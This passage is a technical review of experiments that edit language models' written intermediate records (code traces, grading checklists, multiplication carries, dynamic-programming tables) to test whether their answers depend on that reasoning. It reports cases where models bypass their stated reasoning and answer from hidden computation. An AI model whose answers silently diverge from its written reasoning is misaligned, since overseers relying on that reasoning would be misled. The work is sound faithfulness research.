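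The traces have 3 to 15 steps, and each step lists all the variables again. In a longer trace, `y` may have been 4 for five steps. If the experimenter changes only its last listing, the earlier listings still show 4. A model that answers from one of those is using the trace, but the test counts this as bypass. The edited trace also shows `y` changing to 7 although no line of code changes it. Changing every listing since the last assignment to `y` would avoid both problems.

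### Following in two model families

The table shows how often each Qwen-3 and Llama model, under the standard prompt, predicted the right return value with a trace and how often its answer matched an edited trace (F_OOD).

| Model | Accuracy | F_OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.55 | 0.27 |
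| Qwen3-235B | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Agreement between the model's answer and its own unedited trace (F_ID) rises from 0.26 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.74 in the largest, while the rate at which the answer follows an edited trace (F_OOD) falls from 0.26 to 0.16. The fall isn't steady, since F_OOD is highest at 8 billion parameters and the 14B and 32B models score about the same as the 1.7B model. In the Llama models, F_OOD nearly doubles with size. Llama-3.1 70B has an F_ID of 0.60 and an F_OOD of 0.47, the highest F_OOD of the twelve models.

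Across the twelve models, the correlation between accuracy and following the trace is about −0.2. It is about +0.15 without Qwen3-235B, a very capable model that hardly follows traces at all. These results therefore don't establish that models in general follow traces less as they get better at code.

Ordinary errors can't account for Qwen3-235B's score. The model was consistent before the edit on 74% of functions, but both before and after it on only 15%, so its gap is 0.74 − 0.15 = 0.59. Independent errors alone would give a gap of 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. Llama-3.1 70B has a gap of 0.17, below the 0.24 that independent errors would give at its level of consistency. Of the functions on which each model was consistent before the edit, Llama stayed consistent on 72% and Qwen on 20%.

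Formatting trouble could explain Qwen3-235B's result here. The model probably had such trouble on the fact-checking task, but its accuracy of 0.71 before the edit suggests that it usually returned a readable answer on this one.

### Larger models receive different edits

Part of the fall within the Qwen family could come from the mix of counterfactual edits and corrections, which depends on how often a model's own trace is right. If traces were right about as often as answers, about 71% of the edits for Qwen3-235B were counterfactual, compared with about 26% for Qwen-3 1.7B.

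This difference in the mix could produce the whole fall. Suppose that models of every size followed 10% of counterfactual edits and 32% of corrections. The overall rate would then be 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.74 × 0.32 ≈ 0.26 with the small model's mix and 0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.32 ≈ 0.16 with the large model's mix, the same as the two observed rates. On the other tasks, models mostly followed corrections less often than counterfactual edits, but the reverse is plausible here because a model can also pass a correction by running the code.

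I wouldn't put the whole fall down to the mix, though.

Somov and colleagues also looked at counterfactual edits separately. The 14B and 32B Qwen models followed these edits much less often than smaller Llama and Falcon models did. The share of initially consistent functions that stayed consistent also fell from half for Qwen3-1.7B to a fifth for Qwen3-235B.

A better design would give every model the same kind of edit. Pan and Pan recommend scoring all of a model's attempts, right or wrong, whenever the experimenter can compute what should follow from each edit. This is easy with programs, since an experimenter can change `y = 5` to `y = 7` and expect 14 even if the model was wrong to write 5.

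### Running the code instead of reading the trace

Somov and colleagues suggest that capable code models compute the answer directly from the function and its input. A model that can compute in its activations that `f(3)` returns 8 has little need to read `y` from the trace. They point out that the model follows the written trace more often when it has to pass the trace to a tool.

Lanham and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that larger models might rely less on written reasoning because they can answer without it. They measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Among models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the answer depended on the reasoning most at 13 billion. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in some open models, but they found that small models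 often gave the same answer both times because they favored certain option letters. Once they corrected for this, the measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), and they doubted that it measured faithfulness.

The edit test avoids part of this difficulty. A model that can solve a problem alone will tend to give the same answer with and without reasoning, whether or not it uses the reasoning when it has it. Given an edited trace, the same model can still answer 14, so the test distinguishes a model that doesn't need the trace from one that doesn't use it.

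There is good evidence that some models can predict a program's output without writing out a trace. *CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of running Python programs. The model correctly predicts about two thirds of CRUXEval outputs with no written reasoning and about 88% with a full trace. In a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding execution traces to the training data raised CRUXEval output accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%.

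Whether Qwen3-235B can do the same is unknown, because Somov and colleagues measured accuracy without a record on the other three tasks but not on this one. They also do not report two other measurements that would test their explanation more directly.

The simpler measure is the share of failed edits on which the model gives its original answer. If Qwen3-235B mostly answers 8 in cases like the example, it is bypassing the edit. If it mostly answers 7 or something unrelated, the failures have another cause. This measure would need no new runs because the procedure already collects the answers before and after the edit.

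The other is a run with part of the source code removed. The prompt would keep `return y * 2`, because the model needs the instruction to double `y`, but leave out `y = x + 1` and the call. If the large Qwen then answers 14 far more than 16% of the time, it can read an edited trace, and the omitted code must have kept it from using the edited value.

These checks matter because a model can answer incorrectly after an edit without having ignored the edit. Rahmani (2026) found in *Debugging Code World Models* that strings make up 46% of CRUXEval outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers. A model may therefore read an edited string correctly and still get the last operation wrong. Similarly, Qwen3.8-max solved all 20 of Pan and Pan's original arithmetic problems but gave the solver's answer on only 12 of the edited versions, even though each edit was part of the problem itself.

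### When the code contradicts the trace

In the edited example, the model's input shows that `x` is 3 and `y` is `x + 1`, but the trace gives `y` as 7, which is obviously wrong. The model also has to give the function's return value, and `f(3)` returns 8 regardless of the trace. A careful programmer who noticed the bad entry would answer 8, so it seems unfair to count that answer as a failure.

The usual reply is that the test measures dependence, not good judgment. If the experimenter changes `y` and the answer stays at 8, the answer doesn't depend on that entry, even if the model has good reasons for ignoring the change. Whatever its reasons, editing the entry has failed to steer the model.

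This is right, but a low rate of following shows only that the trace can't override the code, not that the original 8 came from the code. In the unedited run, the model may have used the 4, and it may have rejected the 7 only because it clashed with the code, just as someone who normally reads the total off a receipt may add up the items when the total looks wrong.

Because a model might treat the conflict as a mistake in the prompt, Somov and colleagues also tried prompts that told it which to trust. One version warned that someone might have altered the trace and told the model to give the trace priority. The most forceful version added that the trace was the ultimate truth and that only compliance with it would count. Under those instructions 14 is clearly the right answer, but Qwen3-235B's rate of following the trace stayed between 0.15 and 0.17. Qwen-3 8B went from 0.35 to 0.37. Among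 the smallest models, Llama-3.2 3B rose from 0.24 to 0.35, while Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 0.26 to 0.18. For Qwen3-235B at least, a sensible reading of the task doesn't explain why it ignores the edit.

A prompt could also make the edit less strange by presenting it as a debugging step. Programmers often pause a program in a debugger, change a variable and let the program continue. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) proposes models that imitate a debugger without running the code, and treats debugging as a process in which the current state and the next action determine the next state. Under that description, pausing `f(3)` at its last line and setting `y` to 7 should return 14. If models followed edits more often when the prompt described them this way, the apparent contradiction would be partly why they ignore edits now.

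### Correct operations and unedited states

Rahmani's experiment with CWM changes the other half of the trace. CWM writes each line of code as the program reaches it, together with the state of the variables. Rahmani gave it programs that set five variables and then rearrange their values 8 to 128 times, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. CWM had to get all five final values right.

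On its own, CWM does badly on the long programs, and its accuracy collapses beyond 64 rearrangements. The usual cause is that CWM miscopies a line of the program, not that it updates the state incorrectly. The states after that line are then wrong even if CWM applies the miscopied line perfectly.

Rahmani therefore inserted the correct line into the trace at each step and had CWM predict only the states, a technique called teacher forcing. Accuracy was then 90% even after 128 rearrangements. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the chance that any given update is wrong is 1 − 0.9^(1/128), or about one in 1,200.

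CWM probably reads the previous state to do this. Otherwise it would have to combine up to 128 rearrangements within a forward pass, and on a closely related task, He and colleagues' small transformers did no better than chance without their written intermediate results. CRUXEval functions are much shorter, which may be why a large model can do without the trace there. If so, large models should follow edits more often as programs get longer.

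But this evidence for dependence is indirect, because Rahmani corrected the operations and never edited a state. Teacher forcing shows that CWM can update a state accurately when the program and the trace agree. Somov and colleagues' edit makes them disagree, and CWM might well then use the program instead of the trace.

An experimenter could test this by replacing one value halfway through the trace with a number that appears nowhere else in the program, while still forcing the correct lines. Since each line only moves values around, the edit implies a final state that matches the true one except that the new number replaces the old. CWM would have to write out every state after the edit, so the trace would show the exact line where it returned to the original value, if it did.

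## Giving the last step to a tool, and training models to follow edits

When a model's answer doesn't follow an edit, the model may have ignored the record, or used it but got the last calculation wrong. To tell which, Somov and colleagues repeated the test with a program doing the last calculation. The gap between consistency before and after the edit nearly disappeared, and they conclude that calculation errors caused most of it. On code, however, they describe the models as actively bypassing the record. The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that ignores its record when it answers can still copy that record into a tool.

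### Passing the record to a program

In the tool version of the chemistry task, the model fills in its checklist as before but is told not to compute the grade. It calls a tool named `calculate_score` with an argument such as `{"rubric": [True, False, ...]}`, which lists the marks in order. The tool counts the True values, and the result is taken as the model's answer. Fact-checking works the same way, except that the tool applies the verdict function. For table queries, the model repeats its query word for word and the tool runs it. After an edit, the experimenters prefill the response with the edited record, ending with the words "Final tool call:", so the model only has to write the call.

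They ran this on eight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The gap (F_ID minus F_Strong) mostly fell below 0.03, and no model's gap exceeded 0.03 on AVeriTeC or 0.04 on TabFact. The exceptions were on RiceChem, where the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B.

Somov and colleagues attribute these exceptions to small models' trouble with writing a correct call. That is plausible, since a few errors are enough to produce a gap this size. If a model's errors before and after the edit are independent, a gap of 0.18 could mean the model gets the whole list right about 76% of the time. On an eight-item checklist, that is roughly one wrong mark in thirty. The tool doesn't seem to have helped Falcon-3 3B at all, since its gap is also 0.18 in the main results, where it had no tool.

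Some of the small gaps may also occur because the model fails both before and after the edit. In the paper's later accuracy figures, Llama-3.2 3B reaches the right verdict through the tool on 1% of TabFact statements and 9% of AVeriTeC claims. Both rates are far below what guessing would achieve, so most of its tool calls probably don't run.

The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is also in doubt. When they discuss the tool, Somov and colleagues put the two largest gaps without it at 0.63 (Qwen-3 8B) and 0.62 (Qwen-3 1.7B), but their main results give gaps of 0.72 − 0.31 = 0.41 and 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17. The larger figures were probably carried over from the earlier version of the paper, since they fit its F_Strong values of 0.29 and 0.21 for these models. The tool closes the gap with either set of figures, but the gap for Qwen-3 1.7B is only about a quarter as large in the main results.

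### Why copying doesn't settle the question

Suppose a fact-checking model always takes its verdict from the explanations rather than the checklist. The experimenters edit the checklist so that the implied verdict changes from Supported to Refuted. Without a tool, the model still answers Supported and fails the test. With a tool, it copies the edited checklist into the tool as instructed, the tool returns Refuted, and the model passes. A model that reads the checklist carefully but can't work out the verdict function would produce the same results.

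In the tool experiment, the models mostly copied the edited entries as written instead of silently restoring the original ones, which the evidence supports. This is useful to know for anyone building such a system, although the surrounding software could also read the checklist and compute the grade itself. The grade would then always follow the checklist, but that would not be evidence about the model.

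Somov and colleagues write that models on AVeriTeC seem reluctant to revise a verdict they have already selected, which is hard to reconcile with a computational explanation. But the edited run contains no earlier verdict. To repeat the old one, the model has to reach it again from either the explanations or what it knows about the claim, and both routes count as bypass.

In the later version, routing the answer through a tool also reduced accuracy, averaged over all twelve models, on three of the four tasks.

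| Task | Accuracy when the model answers | Accuracy when the tool answers |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An exact tool can return the right answer only if the record implies it. When a tool took the last step, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on code fell from 0.71 to 0.58, as expected if the model had sometimes answered correctly when its record didn't imply the answer. Malformed tool calls would also lower accuracy, so the drop is only weak evidence that the model bypassed its record.

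### Taking away the input instead

The record-only control, which removes the original input, separates the two explanations better, because the model still has to do the last step itself.

| | Model answers, input present | Model answers, input removed | Tool answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model can't do the last step** | fails | fails | follows |
| **Model bypasses the record** | fails | follows | follows |

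Only the middle column differs between the rows. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B's answers matched the edited checklist for 41% of claims. If that rose to 90% with the explanations removed, the presence of the input would account for 49 points. If it rose only to 45%, most of the failures would come from the model not knowing the verdict function or misapplying it.

For fact-checking, the control should remove the explanations and also hide the claim, because a model may remember from training that the claim is false. The questions can also reveal the claim, so an experimenter could replace them with numbers. The prompt should state the verdict function in full. Otherwise the experimenter still couldn't distinguish a model that can't apply the function from one that has guessed the wrong function.

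*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) applies similar logic to agents that lose access to results they computed earlier. Its first control supplies every result the agent needs. An error in a later condition counts as an effect of missing information only if the agent passed this control. The paper also checks that restored information repairs an answer through its content rather than by lengthening the prompt. The same precaution would suit the record-only control, with unrelated text of similar length replacing the explanations.

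Attention masks can hide the input without deleting it, but measures based on them need checking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* used masks to compare two models on questions where adding a hint had changed their answers. Four other language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A measure of how far the answer probabilities moved when a mask hid the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order. With a state record, it is safer to check directly whether the answer is the one the record implies.

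### Telling the model which source to trust

A clear instruction to trust the record should help a model that ignores edits because they conflict with the input, but not one that can't do the calculation. Somov and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret the results of their stronger prompts. Averaged over the eight smaller models, F_Strong rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on RiceChem and from 0.27 to 0.32 on AVeriTeC, and fell from 0.14 to 0.13 on TabFact. They took these small changes as support for the computational explanation.

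The larger models, which they added later, gave the opposite result on AVeriTeC. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched its own checklist (F_ID) and the edited one (F_OOD).

| Model | F_ID, standard prompt | F_ID, strongest prompt | F_OOD, standard prompt | F_OOD, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
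| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

For Qwen-3 32B, the overall drop after an edit disappears under the stronger prompt. That prompt doesn't include the rule by which a checklist determines a verdict, so it can't have taught the model the function. The model could probably already apply the function, but under the standard prompt it often gave priority to the evidence instead. This is about the best support for bypass in the fact-checking results, although Somov and colleagues read the experiment as evidence against bypass.

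The instruction lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy before any edit from 0.72 to 0.58, so a developer who wants a model to follow its checklist may have to accept less accurate verdicts. It also doesn't work for every model. Qwen-3 8B became less consistent even with its own checklist, which suggests that the longer prompt disrupted something other than which source it used. On RiceChem, the strongest prompt raised Qwen3-235B's F_Strong from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.27 to 0.17. On code, as described earlier, it hardly affected the largest model.

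### Training on preferred answers

Somov and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. To teach a model to follow the checklist, a pair could mark a grade of 6 as better than a grade of 7 when the checklist has six True marks.

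The clearest gain was for Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem, where F_Strong was 0.52 under the standard prompt, 0.63 under the strongest prompt and 0.73 after DPO. The table compares the standard model with the average of three training runs. The last column is the share of initially consistent items that stayed consistent after the edit (F_Strong divided by F_ID).

| Task | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong | Stayed consistent |
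|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

On RiceChem, most of the improvement has little to do with edits. The model became much better at giving the grade that its own checklist implies, and F_Strong rose with it. The gap between the two measures grew slightly, from 0.11 to 0.13. Before training, the model's grade matched 71% of the edited checklists. After training, the rate was between 73% (if every match after the edit came from an item that was also consistent before it) and 87% (if the model also matched the edited checklist on all of the other 14%). So training may have made the model noticeably better at following edits, or hardly better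 at all. Its accuracy didn't change, which makes sense if the main problem is that the checklists are wrong.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the large apparent gain in accuracy on AVeriTeC, where the trained model still does not reliably follow edits. In the earlier version of the paper, the *untrained* Qwen-3 8B had an accuracy of 0.91 and an F_Strong of 0.29 on this task, almost exactly the figures given for the trained model. The gap of 0.63 between its F_ID and F_Strong implies an F_ID of 0.92, which also matches. The trained model was probably evaluated under the older setup, in which case DPO changed almost nothing on this task. The TabFact accuracies raise a similar concern, since the untrained model scored 0.68 in the earlier version.

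The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, barely improved. Its F_Strong rose from 0.27 to 0.29 on RiceChem and from 0.26 to 0.29 on AVeriTeC. On code, its results varied too much between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.14) to support much of a conclusion, mostly because of formatting failures. Somov and colleagues call the overall improvement from preference optimization substantial, which seems fair for one model on one task.

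### Training the answer to depend on the text

Other training methods don't need a known implied answer, but this makes it harder to say what they teach. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step of written reasoning with a counterfactual statement and scores the step by how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. For a question *q*, an answer *a*, reasoning *r* and altered reasoning *r*′, the score is

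log p(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log p(*a* | *q*, *r*′),

and fine-tuning aims to increase it. Suppose that changing B's coins from 5 to 9 lowers the probability of the answer 6 from 0.9 to 0.1. The score is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2, whether the lost probability went to 10, which is the implied answer, or was scattered over a dozen wrong numbers. Training on this score can teach a model to be sensitive to its reasoning without teaching it to calculate from it.

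A more drastic approach is to hide the question when the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write reasoning from a question and then predict the answer from the reasoning alone. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version trained the same way that could still see the question. The gap was larger on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the model scored 55.5% without the question and 68.7% with it. On a task of adding many numbers, it scored 98.0% without the question and 97.0% with it. Before training, the model listed the numbers and wrote a wrong total. Afterwards it wrote a running sum, much like a state record.

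Viteri and colleagues also found that corrupting the reasoning did more damage to these models than to ones that could see the question when they answered. This is partly true by construction, because a model without the question can't use it to make up for the corruption. The result also doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the steps. The model can still see the question while it writes the reasoning, so it could work out the answer then and state it at the end. Viteri and colleagues argue against hidden encodings by showing that the reasoning also helps other models, including the old and weak GPT-2. But a plainly stated answer would help GPT-2 too. Editing the running sum would be a better test, provided the text ended before the total.

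*Faithfulness as Information Flow* blocks the direct route from prompt to answer, but only during training updates. One variant stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt when the update is computed. Another lets them attend to it but blocks the learning signal along that route. In experiments with models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, these and related methods made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning. After training, the model's answer can still draw on the prompt directly and bypass that reasoning.

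### A program that can't see the picture

Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, put the separation into the system itself. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at a visual puzzle and writes down the problem as a JSON object. It also writes a Python program that takes this object as its only input. The program can't see the image. For a puzzle about pouring water between jugs, the record might be

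`{"capacities": [11,9,8,4,3], "initial": [1,1,8,3,1], "target": [5,0,3,3,3]}`

and the program searches for the shortest sequence of pours.

To test whether the programs use the record, Jin and colleagues took 200 puzzles from each of two datasets, AlgoPuzzleVQA and PuzzleVQA, all of which the saved programs had already answered correctly. They edited the record, updating every copy of a changed value, and reran the program unchanged. Separate reference programs confirmed that each counterfactual edit made a valid puzzle with a different answer among the options. An arbitrary edit can make a puzzle unsolvable. In the jug puzzle, for example, the initial and target amounts both add up to 14, so adding a unit to one jug in the initial list would make the target unreachable.

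| Record | AlgoPuzzleVQA | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original (correct by selection) | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual edit | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Answer-preserving edit | 100% | 98.5% |

These rates are much higher than those for language models that answer by themselves, but they aren't evidence that a language model follows edited records, because running a saved program involves no language model. The program can't return to the image either, but the model had seen the image and could have written the answer into the program. Such a program would get every original and every answer-preserving edit right and every counterfactual edit wrong. The high scores on counterfactual edits show that this rarely happened.

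In nine of the 17 counterfactual failures, the program computed the right new value but returned either no option or one that didn't match it. Only eight of the 400 programs gave a wrong or missing answer outright. The selection favors the programs, though, because it included only those that had solved the original puzzle and only edits that the reference programs could check. The AlgoPuzzleVQA sample covers seven of the dataset's 18 puzzle families, and nearly a third of it is jug puzzles.

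If the software takes its answer directly from the program, the record is the only source of the answer at that stage. In normal use, Vis2State instead returns the program's result to the model, which can still see the image and submits the final answer itself. The model can also answer without running a program, as it did in one example where it matched colored tiles by inspection. To test whether the whole system follows its record, an experimenter would have to edit the record, return the program's result for the edited version to the model, and see which answer the model submits.

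With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Vis2State scored 0.8 to 6.0 points higher on four benchmarks than a version with the same tools but no required record. In Somov and colleagues' tests, by contrast, using a tool lowered accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that Vis2State's model can make up to 22 calls, checking the image again and revising the record or program when something fails, while Somov and colleagues' models get one attempt. On a matched sample of solved puzzles, the extra work took 1.7 to 2.8 times as many output tokens.

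These methods don't ensure that the record is accurate or that the program is correct. If a wall is recorded in the wrong cell, the program solves the wrong maze, and a program with a mistaken rule can solve the right maze badly. Jin and colleagues took the questions that the same model had got wrong without tools and sorted them by type of error. Vis2State correctly answered 75.9% of those where the model had failed at search or computation, but only 55.4% of those where it had misread the image.

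## Changed cells in a dynamic-programming table and changed carries in multiplication

In most of the tests so far, the models had no special training in keeping a record and could often reach the answer without one. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, instead fine-tuned one small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out its intermediate results when doing long multiplication and when finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Without these steps, the model mostly failed at the larger problems. They then changed one written number, let the model write the rest, and checked whether the result was the one the changed number implied.

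The model followed about three quarters of the edits in multiplication and a larger share in the grid. Zhu and colleagues conclude that written intermediate results work like variables in a computer program. The multiplication results mostly support this, except when a number is multiplied by 1. The grid results are harder to interpret because many edits to a grid shouldn't change the answer.

### The two procedures

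In long multiplication, the model takes the second number one digit at a time, from the right, and multiplies each digit of the first number by it. It adds the carry from the previous step, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest. For 8493 × 7 the steps are:

| Step | Product plus incoming carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21 + 0 = 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 × 7 | 63 + 2 = 65 | 5 | 6 |
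| 4 × 7 | 28 + 6 = 34 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 × 7 | 56 + 3 = 59 | 9 | 5 |

The last carry and the digits, read from the bottom up, give the partial result 59451. The model writes one block like this for each digit of the second number and then adds the partial results. The paper's pseudocode swaps the digit and the carry, but its examples don't. The model never writes the middle column in full. In a typical line, "7*2=14, digit 5, carry 1", it has added an earlier carry of 1 to the 14 without writing that step.

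The grid task asks for a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, that collects the largest possible sum. *Dynamic programming* solves such a problem by solving smaller versions of it once and storing the results. If *W*(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of the grid, the best sum on any path that ends there is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = *W*(*i*, *j*) + max(*D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1)).

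Each cell in the top row and left column depends on only one neighbor. The model writes the values of *D* row by row in a table of the same shape as the grid, and the last cell is the answer.

### Why the model needs the written steps

For most problem sizes, Zhu and colleagues generated 100,000 random problems and trained on 90% of them. When they trained the model to answer directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. It also failed as the grids grew. With the written steps, its multiplication was nearly perfect.

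The usual explanation is that a model can't complete such a long chain of dependent steps in one forward pass. Every path through a 5 × 5 grid crosses nine cells, and the best sum at each cell after the first depends on the best sum at the cell before it.

But this can't be the full explanation for multiplication at this size. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. They included the steps in the training data at first, then removed them a few at a time. When they trained the same network on questions and answers alone, it got less than 1% right, as did a twelve-layer one.

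They trace the failure to the middle digits of the product. If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the ones before, and so on, then digit *k* of the product depends on every *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* ≤ *k*. With ordinary training, the network learns the digits at the two ends and then stops improving. The successful network stores products of digit pairs in its activations at earlier positions and retrieves them when it writes the answer.

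Qwen-2.5-1.5B needs the intermediate steps because of how it learned the task, and another model of the same size might not. This dependence is still useful for an edit test, because a model that can't multiply 8493 by 8877 directly can't restore the original answer directly either. Any bypass of the written state has to happen within a single step.

### Changing one number

Zhu and colleagues tested multiplication of two four-digit numbers and dynamic programming on 4 × 4 grids. They replaced one number in the model's own working, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Researchers can therefore see the later entries as well as the final answer, whereas Somov and colleagues' models wrote only a return value after an edited program trace.

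In multiplication, an edit could change a digit, a carry, a partial result in the list to be added, the first running total, or the final product. The replacement had the same number of digits as the original and, if it had more than one, the same first digit.

One successful edit changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7. The next total becomes 63 + 4 = 67, so its digit is 7 instead of 5, and the partial result should be 59471, as the model wrote. If the full problem were 8493 × 8877, the final product should also rise by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381.

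| Outcome of a multiplication edit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Shortcut on an easy multiplication | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Mistake in adding the partial results | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial result conflicts with its digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Mistake in copying a partial result | 6 | 0.1% |
| Other | 56 | 0.6% |

A rate of 73.8% is strong evidence of dependence. Every edit changes the implied product, so a model that ignored the edits would score zero, and random guessing would do no better. The edits also include many values that can't occur in correct working. The largest possible carry for a multiplier *m* is *m* − 1, so a carry of 9 never occurs, but a random replacement can easily produce one.

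The rate combines hard and trivial edits. When the final product is changed, the model only has to repeat the new number on the next line, but when a carry is changed, it has to propagate the change through several more steps and an addition. Zhu and colleagues don't report separate rates, so the rate for carries alone could be rather different.

The error categories show where the working becomes inconsistent, which isn't always enough to identify bypass. Suppose the model writes the edited digits for 8493 × 7 but then writes 59451, the correct product. This would presumably count as a partial result that conflicts with its digits, but so would a wrong number such as 58471, which is just a mistake and not a return to the correct product. Counting how many of the 496 conflicts match the original product would separate the two. Some of the addition mistakes could also be bypass, since an unedited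 copy of a partial result may still appear a few lines above the edited one.

### The shortcut when multiplying by 1

The largest group of failures comes from multiplications that are too easy, usually because one of the numbers is 0 or 1. In the paper's example, the experimenters changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The model used the 9 in the next digit, as it should, but then wrote the partial result as if the carry were still 0.

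Suppose the edited carry was the first one. The next step is then 6 × 1 + 9 = 15, which gives a digit of 5 and a carry of 1. The step after that is 9 × 1 + 1 = 10, and the last is 7 × 1 + 1 = 8. The digits are now 8057, so the partial result should be 8,057,000, but the shortcut gives 7,967,000.

The model therefore follows the edited carry for part of the block but bypasses it in the product at the end. An experimenter who checked only the next digit would have counted the edit as followed, and one who checked only the product would have concluded that the model never read the carry.

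When the multiplier is 1, the carries are always 0, so copying the first number gives the same result as assembling the written digits in every such training example. Training therefore doesn't discourage the shortcut of copying, which is the simpler rule to learn. In a block with a multiplier of 7, the written digits help because without them the model would have to multiply a four-digit number by 7 in one step.

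In these easy blocks, the model probably bypasses most edits. About 18% of the digits in a random four-digit number are 0 or 1. Even if all 9,999 edits had changed a digit or a carry and were spread evenly across the blocks, only about 1,780 would have been in blocks with such a multiplier. If nearly all of the 1,291 shortcut errors came from those blocks, the model failed on more than 70% of the edits there. Excluding the shortcut errors, it followed 85% of the edits.

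The 73.8% average is therefore a poor guide to any single entry. The model uses its record in most places but bypasses it where the written values are easiest to do without. This does no harm in ordinary use, since copying a number is a correct way to multiply it by 1. But it matters to anyone who wants to steer the model by changing an entry, or who treats a successful edit in one block as evidence about another.

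Some evidence suggests that written carries also matter to models that choose their own layout. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Dalton blocked attention to one part of the written working at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later steps and the answer. After the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen parts. The model from the previous stage was similarly sensitive to carries, but writing them didn't improve its accuracy as much. This method measures dependence more loosely than Zhu and colleagues' edits do, because blocking a carry doesn't imply a particular new digit.

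### When a changed cell should leave the answer alone

Edits to the grid table succeeded clearly more often than edits in multiplication. The shortcut explains part of the difference. The difference may also arise because a grid edit can succeed without the model doing anything.

A 2 × 2 grid is enough to show how. Let the weights be 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row:

| Weights | | Best sums | |
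|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The last cell is max(4, 3) + 4 = 8. Three edits to the best sums have quite different consequences:

| Edit | Last cell | What an answer of 8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| bottom left, 3 → 2 | max(4, 2) + 4 = 8 | following or bypass |
| bottom left, 3 → 6 | max(4, 6) + 4 = 10 | not following |
| top right, 4 → 9 | max(9, 3) + 4 = 13 | not following |

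The first edit preserves the answer, so a model should give 8 whether it uses the table or ignores it. The second edit changes the same cell by a larger amount and can distinguish these models, but an answer of 8 still has more than one explanation. The model may have recomputed the sum from the weights, or it may have read the table and added 4 to the cell above without comparing the two. The third edit helps separate these explanations, because a model that always uses the cell above would give 13, while one that recomputes from the weights would still give 8.

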